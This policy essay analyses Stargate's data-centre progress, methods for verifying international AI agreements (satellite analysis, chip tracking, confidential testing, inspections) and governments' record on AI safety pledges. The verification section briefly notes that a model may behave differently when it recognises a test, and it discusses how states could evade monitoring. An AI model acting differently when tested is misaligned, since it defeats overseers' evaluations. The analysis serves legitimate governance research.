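The companies behind Stargate said in January 2025 that they would start spending the first $100 billion of their four-year, $500 billion plan immediately. They soon also described the plan as 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which works out at $50 billion per gigawatt. Connected electrical power is a better measure to watch than announced spending, because the same dollar can be announced twice, once when a company agrees to rent computing power and again when the landlord borrows money to build it.

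The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction when the companies announced Stargate with President Trump. Oracle began delivering Nvidia chips there in June 2025, and parts of the site were running AI workloads by that September. The companies then named five more sites and said that Stargate had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and would bring over $400 billion of investment over the next three years. These figures were plans, and most of the sites were at an early stage.

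By early December 2026, 47% of the four years had passed, so at a steady pace the companies would have spent about $235 billion and had 4.7 gigawatts running. The Abilene site was designed for 1.2 gigawatts, 12% of the promised power, and was due to be completed in mid-2026. Other sites may add to that, but several began construction only in 2025 or later. Large data centres tend to come into service in big steps towards the end, so falling behind a steady pace at this stage doesn't mean the plan has failed.

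In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene beyond its original size. The original 1.2 gigawatts didn't change, but the companies were able to change their plans quickly without breaking a promise, because the January 2025 announcement named no capacity for any site. Grid connections, gas turbines, and installed chips are better evidence of follow-through because they would be expensive to abandon. Britain's pledge is much smaller, since Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts and Abilene's design is about 240 times as large.

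Stargate differs from the Chinese targets in who loses if it fails. The US government would lose only some prestige, but Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and its lenders and shareholders will lose money if OpenAI can't pay the rent. They therefore have strong reasons to find out how construction is going, and Oracle has to publish audited accounts.

It is also hard to say how much the White House announcement changed. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres and most of it outside Stargate. American computing capacity would therefore have grown very quickly even without the announcement, so a rise in the national total can't show that Stargate is on schedule. Judging the pledge requires following each of its named sites.

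## What can outsiders verify about another country's AI?

Researchers can follow Stargate's sites from space because data centres are large, hot and stationary. Most of what governments promise about AI is harder to see. The table is ordered from the easiest things to check to the hardest.

| What to check | Evidence | Who can get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of a public model | Tests on the model | Anyone | Models the developer keeps to itself |
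| Data centres and their power supply | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Anyone who can pay for the images | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Number of AI chips | Sales and production records, inspections | Researchers roughly, governments and chipmakers better | Chips with no known owner |
| Size of a training run | Developers' statements, records of chip use | Outsiders can test a claim, but only inspectors can confirm it | Runs that nobody announced |
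| Quality of a safety test | Test reports, access to the model | The developer and anyone it lets in | Whether the test measured the real danger |
| Secret military use | Spies, defectors, intercepted messages | Intelligence agencies | Probably most of it |

### Public models

Anyone can test a model that a company has released, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreigners can run those models on their own machines. Such tests are the best evidence of what another country's AI can do, because testers get the results without going through officials.

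Public testing is a good way to check a country's claim to have an AI capability, but a poor way to check a promise of restraint. A test score shows only the minimum a country can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that public products reveal nothing about the systems a state uses privately, for example for cyberattacks or disinformation. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it answers a dangerous question, the tester can't tell whether its safeguards were always weak or someone removed them.

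### Data centres

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group learns of new data centres from news reports and company announcements, then looks for them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The group estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its size and its fans, and then calculates

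power used by the computers = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Nebraska, the group counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

The method can produce large errors if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the group first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects four out of five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Stargate's site in Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the group settled on 147. The site has eight buildings, so the total is just under 1.2 gigawatts, which matches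 the companies' figure. This match is slightly weaker evidence for the method because some of the six sources were direct reports of the site's capacity.

By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is much thinner. In September the database had 86 sites, of which Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the data, counts three as Chinese. Globaia attributes the gap to the limits of open sources. Many American local governments publish building and air-quality permits online, while an analyst studying a Chinese site may have little more than pictures.

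Pictures can still reveal a lot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This comparison shows more about how far China has got with its own chips than a national total does.

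*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Missing small sites hardly matters for judging a capability pledge, since governments don't boast about small data centres. Satellite images also can't show who is renting the chips or what the chips are computing, which matters for almost every safety pledge.

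### Chips

Counting chips provides some of the missing information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Such counts can test an official figure, such as the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI capacity that China reported for 2025. That figure is believable only if the ministry counted 16-bit calculations. Reaching it would then take about 1.6 million H100s, which is the same order of magnitude as the outside count, and the ministry probably included older, weaker chips that the researchers left out. If the ministry counted 32-bit calculations, reaching the figure would take about 24 million H100s, more than all the AI chips in the world.

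Governments could verify much more than researchers can if they had the chipmakers' records. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend following new chips from these factories to the data centres that install them. They think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly make several sites work as one.

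Tracking works less well for the millions of chips already sold, and it doesn't show how chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the size of China's stock and concludes that the American government can't know how China uses those chips without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would make sellers and cloud companies identify their clients.

### Training runs

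An outsider who knows how many chips a developer has can calculate the largest training run it could have carried out. A company with 50,000 chips can't use more than 50,000 × 24 × 90, or 108 million, chip-hours in 90 days. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tries this sort of plausibility test on a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The analysis draws on a leaked transcript in which Liang, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, discussed Huawei's systems in detail, but outsiders can't count on leaks.

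An upper estimate of a developer's computing power can reveal an exaggerated claim, but it can't show that a developer with plenty of chips refrained from a large training run. To establish that, inspectors have to check how the chips were used. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that need 10.8 million chip-hours or more (5,000 chips for 90 days), and a country has a data centre with 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm that more than half of those chip-hours went to permitted work, too few remain for a banned run.

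Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to confirm how an operator is using its AI chips. The operator could keep a register of the chips' work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust to check that the results match. Inspectors could also examine the code once, record how much power the chips draw while running it, and afterwards monitor only the power. Another option is to group the chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A pod could still answer users' questions in text, but the pods couldn't share data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need checks soon, because it uses existing technology and inspectors don't have to see any code. However, it might prevent the chips from handling permitted work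 with images or video.

Repeating the work may be difficult. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* objects that every piece of software in the data centre has to behave identically each time, and that any update can break this. The commenter accepts that researchers have managed it for running a single model, but expects that requiring it for every job would mean re-engineering everything. Scher and Thiergart's sampling would reduce the amount of work to repeat, but not the number of programs that have to behave identically.

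### Safety tests

A developer can publish a test report, but the United Nations' advisers warn in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. According to Scher and Thiergart, an outsider needs to know that the developer tested the same model it is using, that neither side could tamper with the test or steal from the other, and that the test measures something important. They describe the science of testing as still in its early stages, so the third question would remain open even if the first two were settled.

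Someone inspecting a computer in person learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out. The best candidate is confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips. Both sides agree on a test program in advance, the chip runs it on encrypted data, and a digital signature shows that the result came from that program. The tester never sees the model's weights, and the developer can't alter the result. Confidential computing works today on a small scale for work that isn't very sensitive. Protecting a government's most valuable models would need much better security.

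Some important promises can't be checked with a single test, because a company might test a model thoroughly and then let its own staff use it in dangerous ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also look at how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. It proposes a scale of assurance levels to show readers how much they can conclude from an audit. Level 1 would be the baseline for all frontier developers, and the most advanced ones would soon have to reach level 2. These audits depend on unpublished company information, so foreign governments would have to negotiate for access.

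### Military use

Outsiders could hardly check the reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. An observer watching a missile launch can't see whether a person approved it and may not find out afterwards. Nuclear arms control was easier to verify because satellites could count missile silos and experts could measure the results against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where researchers can't yet inspect a system's workings well enough for experts everywhere to accept their findings.

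Most verification proposals leave small systems out. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task. Rival armed forces are also the least likely organisations to admit inspectors. According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities is difficult to achieve in the near term. That leaves the checking to intelligence agencies, which rarely publish their evidence. The public will mostly have to judge each government's promises by what it would lose if a rival caught it breaking them.

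### Why a promise to refrain is harder to check

A government can show outsiders a data centre it promised to build, but proving that it has kept a promise not to build something is harder, because it would have to show that it isn't doing so anywhere in the country. If a search finds nothing, how much that should reassure outsiders depends on how good the search was.

Let c be the chance, before any search, that a country is complying, and d the chance that the search would find a violation if there were one. If the search finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the country is complying becomes

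c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d)).

If outsiders are initially 70% confident that a country is keeping a commitment, a search that finds no violations raises that estimate to 82% if it would have caught half of all violations, and to 96% if it would have caught 90%. If outsiders have no way to detect a violation, the estimate stays at 70% however many years pass without bad news.

The Biological Weapons Convention was close to that last case. It took effect in 1975 without any inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments began to grasp the size of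 the weapons programme, which had employed tens of thousands of people, only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak.

Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared and found it all in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a huge secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had been going on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had been visiting for years. They had checked that Iraq's declarations were accurate but not that they were complete. In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a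 country gives inspectors more information and access to places it hasn't declared.

Baker and colleagues, who started from a framework that the same agency uses, make both accuracy and completeness part of their scheme. A verifier would have to confirm four things:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work follows the rules.
- The known data centres aren't doing other large-scale work as well.
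- There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will probably do so where detection is least likely, so the weakest of the four checks determines d, the probability of detecting a violation. If the first three checks would each catch 95% of violations and the fourth only 10%, finding no violations raises a 70% estimate that the government is complying to only 72%.

The fourth check also weakens the most as dangerous models need fewer chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think governments could keep watching registered data centres and new chips even if the threshold for concern fell a long way, but small hidden sites would become too hard to find. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the start, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before it began.

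### The main proposals and how ready they are

After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle check all four things on its own, so one layer's failure wouldn't ruin the whole system.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own work for confidential checking | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side doesn't trust |
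| Network taps | Jointly approved devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power and other signs of how hard chips are working | Needs secure computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
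| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

They think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. States could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Satellite images, the public's best tool, are only a supplement in this scheme because they are less robust.

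Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. The Soviet case is a reason for caution, because the programme had tens of thousands of employees, yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to reach the West. The Soviet Union had no scheme to protect whistleblowers, and foreigners had no right to interview employees. An agreement that provided both might do better, but its success would still depend on whether employees trusted the protection.

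Scher and Thiergart give estimates of how long each measure would take to prepare.

| Measure | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips in data centres | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches for data centres and chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
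| Secure processor in a tamper-proof box beside each AI chip | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years |
| Full monitoring built into the AI chips themselves | 3–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could check many agreements even at short notice if they were willing to open their data centres, because access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They also say that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research first. They made these estimates in November 2024, so a measure that needed two years of work could be ready now, but only if somebody funded it. An agreement can also fall back on cruder measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis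 and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which operators would switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western experts together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check, and divide the ways of checking them into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, oversight relies on people such as auditors and inspectors, proof on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres. They regard the three as complementary. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing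 and discussion with governments and companies, but they give no general verdict on readiness.

Outsiders can check a pledge only if its drafters can restate it as a specific claim, such as "The developer ran this set of tests on this model before releasing it." An auditor, a signed test result and a record from the chips could each support that claim. No technology would let outsiders verify a pledge as vague as "Make AI safe."

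Other researchers also think large-scale verification is achievable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, with serious effort, governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. But the field is small and its experts often work together. Researchers from Scher and Thiergart's institute contributed to the Oxford report, and two of the Safe AI Forum paper's 12 authors also worked on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which names verification as one of those areas. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. No government has yet tested a full system against a determined rival.

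### Secrecy

Governments may refuse checks because the checks give away secrets. A contributor to the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that in AI the usual problems of verification make each other worse. Better monitoring reveals more valuable information, and protecting that information leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more monitoring. For example, if a treaty required the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, each country might have to reveal how much spare computing power it has to show that it had declared them all. That information would be valuable to its rival.

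The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that a checker doesn't need to see the secret information. A contributor to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes techniques that let one country run an agreed test on its own private data and send the other only the result, with evidence that it ran the test correctly. A "pass" or "fail" reveals very little. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with the American developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. The idea has supporters in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University argues that developers could keep tamper-evident records of what a model did and prove things about it to outsiders without revealing its weights or data.

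The pilot showed that the method can run, but it involved a friendly government and a willing company, so it did not show whether rivals would trust it. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the equipment. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could jointly review an existing design or develop a new one. They also suggest putting two processors in every device, one made by each side, and shutting the device down if their outputs disagree.

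They would also have an international body test a random sample of the finished devices. If someone has compromised n devices and the testers examine a share p of all of them, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one device in a thousand at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If 5,000 were compromised, the chance would be more than 99%. The test would still have to detect the fault.

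Companies also have reason to object, because their code and model weights are most of what they own. The Chatham House analysts thought that China could not accept terms that opened these to outsiders, and American companies would probably be no more willing. But Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre's location is far less useful to a competitor than the model inside it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Countries that won't discuss training runs might still agree to exchange lists of chips and sites.

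### Progress that weakens the limits

Limits on compute become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. In the example of the data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors had to account for just over half of the chips' time. If better methods halve the computing needed for an equally dangerous model, inspectors have to account for more than 75%, and after another halving, more than 87.5%. Fast progress also makes it hard to decide how often inspectors should visit. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* raises this problem and favours building checks into the chips instead.

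A treaty could try to slow AI progress by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions but leaves open which research they should cover. This is a serious gap because inspectors can't look for violations until someone has defined them, and research can be done on a small number of computers.

Growth in the number of chips makes a pause on frontier AI harder to sustain, even if AI methods don't improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to such a pause. If their stocks of compute keep growing, a country that secretly restarts will catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Suppose, hypothetically, that a secret effort would take 12 months at the start of the pause and compute doubles every year. The effort would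 take six months after one year and three months after two. If the other country needs three months to detect the effort and respond, the agreement stops being safe after two years. In Gan's own example, cooperation can last until about month 19. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but the shrinking response time doesn't, so an outsider should expect a pause to become less credible with age unless its monitoring improves.

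Baker and colleagues accept that no system of checks can forever prevent violations at a fixed level of capability. They think verification should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments understand each new danger and can prepare defences before many others can produce it. If governments need longer to prepare, they could also limit AI chip production, which Baker and colleagues call costly.

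## Have governments kept the AI safety pledges they have made?

Governments have kept most of the AI safety promises that required them to hold a meeting, found an institute or publish a report. They have done much worse with promises to put legal duties on AI companies, and have postponed, weakened or withdrawn many of them. Outsiders can check this from public laws, budgets and lists of signatories, without satellites or special chips.

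### Four summits

Since 2023 governments have held four large AI summits. The table compares what they promised with what happened afterwards.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Main promise by governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended | Study the risks together and meet again in 2024 | Kept |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Not kept |
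| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Too vague to judge |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Neither the United States nor China | Nothing concrete | Nothing to judge |

Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) records the promise at Bletchley to meet again in 2024, which governments kept in Seoul that May. They also backed an international scientific report on AI risks, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. In the rest of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments asked more of companies than of themselves. They gave the developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but undertook only to "encourage" openness about dangerous capabilities, which is a hard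 promise to break.

The most demanding promise came from the Seoul summit, where ministers undertook to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to have proposals ready for Paris nine months later. Such a threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a chemical weapon. The governments had not agreed on any thresholds by the time they met in Paris. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in the AI safety rules of Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

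Thresholds are technically difficult, and they are also more awkward for governments than meetings are, because a government that has called a capability unacceptable has to act when a company builds a model that has it. Companies went further than governments on thresholds. Sixteen of them promised in Seoul to publish their own before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025, though companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves.

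At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. China and India signed. Signing was a poor guide to which countries were doing safety work, because the British and American institutes had recently jointly tested two leading models before their release and published the results.

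The New Delhi declaration had the least content, although it had the most support. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the breakdown as 86 countries and two organisations, and reports that the text contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. The count later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal.

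About three times as many governments therefore signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but they promised less. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow treaties would lead us to expect this, since governments have little reason to stay out of an agreement that requires nothing of them. India also invited many more countries than Britain had, which explains part of the increase. Either way, a government's signature in New Delhi is weak evidence of what it will do.

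### The institutes

The safety institutes are the most solid result of the summits. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes, keeping another promise from the Seoul summit, although some members didn't yet have an institute.

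The institutes' budgets differed widely. Britain started with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first full year. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years. These sums are small compared with what companies spend on a single large model, but Britain's was enough to hire people who could test such models.

Both leading institutes have since changed their names. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said that its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes carried on testing models, though the British remit became narrower and an outsider might suspect that the governments had redefined their pledges. The American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese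 company DeepSeek in autumn 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) confirmed that the British institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

The British committee of MPs praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about incidents, or changing anything if it disagrees with the company about a risk. The published tests show that testing takes place, but not what share of new models the institute sees, because nobody publishes a list of the models that companies kept back.

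The American centre is more vulnerable because no law establishes it. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary could probably close the institute, just as one renamed it.

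### Two American orders

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The order used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. It also gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. A year later the White House announced that they had completed all of the more than 100 tasks due by then.

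The White House assessed its own progress on the order, but many of the tasks had results that outsiders could see, such as a published guideline. By the usual measures, this was one of the best-kept AI safety promises anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but had not finished it.

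Agencies' progress in carrying out Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a poor guide to whether the order would last. Agencies could meet its short deadlines within one presidency, but its reporting requirement was meant to continue indefinitely and depended on who won the next election. Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order, so his chance of winning was the best available estimate of the chance that it would end.

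A president can also restore a policy by executive order. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated as a sharp change of direction. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can decline and the government gains no power to approve or block a release, whereas Biden's order had required reports.

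Outsiders will find it harder to judge Trump's order than Biden's. The order provides for classified benchmarks (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026), so the public can't know which abilities the government is testing for. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unreleased as concern about AI threats grew. There are good reasons to keep a test for cyberattack skills secret, since a developer could train a model to pass it, but they don't apply to basic facts such as which companies have agreed to take part and how many models the government has assessed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*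 (2026), which discusses how to strengthen the order, argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

### Britain's missing law

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election in July 2024. The new government said in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the speech of May 2026 didn't mention an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

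The change of wording within weeks of the election, from "introducing" a law to seeking to establish one, was an early warning. It is easy to check whether a government has introduced a law, but a government can seek to establish one for years.

Ministers have since given reasons for not legislating. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a large language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Lawyers quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought he had overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a lawsuit by the owners, and copyright law doesn't stop a developer who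 buys licences from training any model it wants. It also doesn't prevent a dangerous model trained in California from being used in Britain.

In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more serious reason. He told the BBC that one country could not pass an AI law alone, and that such a law might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He was rejecting calls for compulsory independent tests, and pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

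*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no AI law and the EU has a strict one, so the EU's law may account for up to four percentage points. Even that is probably too high, because the EU also has tougher rules on data and competition. A British law limited to a handful of companies would presumably affect fewer releases, although a company might withhold its best model.

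It is also difficult to see what Reynolds knew in 2026 that Labour didn't know in 2024, when American companies already dominated frontier AI. The promise may have been sincere, and the government may have become more afraid of the consequences of keeping it, particularly once Washington became hostile to foreign rules on American technology companies. But an outsider could have seen in 2024 that the burden would fall on powerful foreign companies, while the benefits would go to the whole public, which was not organised.

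The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament passed that ban in 2025. The victims were identifiable, the harm was already happening and hardly anyone opposed the ban.

The government may yet acquire some power over AI developers by another route. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them. Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Smith has reason to describe the power broadly, but even if the description is right, ministers could choose not to use it, and they would first have to consult industry and write detailed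 regulations. Parliament could therefore give the government a power to require tests, which the business secretary has said it doesn't want.

### Europe's moved deadlines

The EU put its promises into law with the AI Act of 2024, which set different start dates for different duties. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect on time in February 2025, as did duties for the makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The largest set of duties, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

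The EU amended the law to postpone that date. The new date is 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, described this as the very last minute.

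The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. It wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies. Fixed dates are easier for outsiders to check, but also easier to miss if the standards are late again.

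The EU missed the date it gave, so a strict assessor should mark the promise as broken. But this differs from what happened in Washington, because the high-risk duties still exist and the EU had to change a law to postpone them. That took months of public negotiation and two sets of votes, so companies and outsiders could see the change coming. The EU has postponed the duties once and could do so again, so the new date deserves a little less confidence than the old one did in 2024.

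The amendment also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Britain and the EU therefore both acted on sexual deepfakes while delaying broader duties on AI companies. Smaller changes eased the rules. For example, providers got until December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content so that others can detect it, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm.

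### China's rules and pledges

China has the strictest rules of the four on one kind of AI risk and mostly voluntary ones on the rest. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a technical standard issued in early 2024, they are to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

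This is an official numerical threshold, which the governments that met in Seoul never produced. But the standard mostly covers political content, discrimination and other illegal output, and does little to address whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how strict the tests were.

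China's rule on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, as announced that March. A year later, the EU was still giving companies more time to comply with its version. Chinese regulators' promises have lasted even though such rules need no vote in the legislature and so should be as easy to reverse as an American executive order. This is probably because the government wants control of online content for its own reasons and does not face an election that could replace it.

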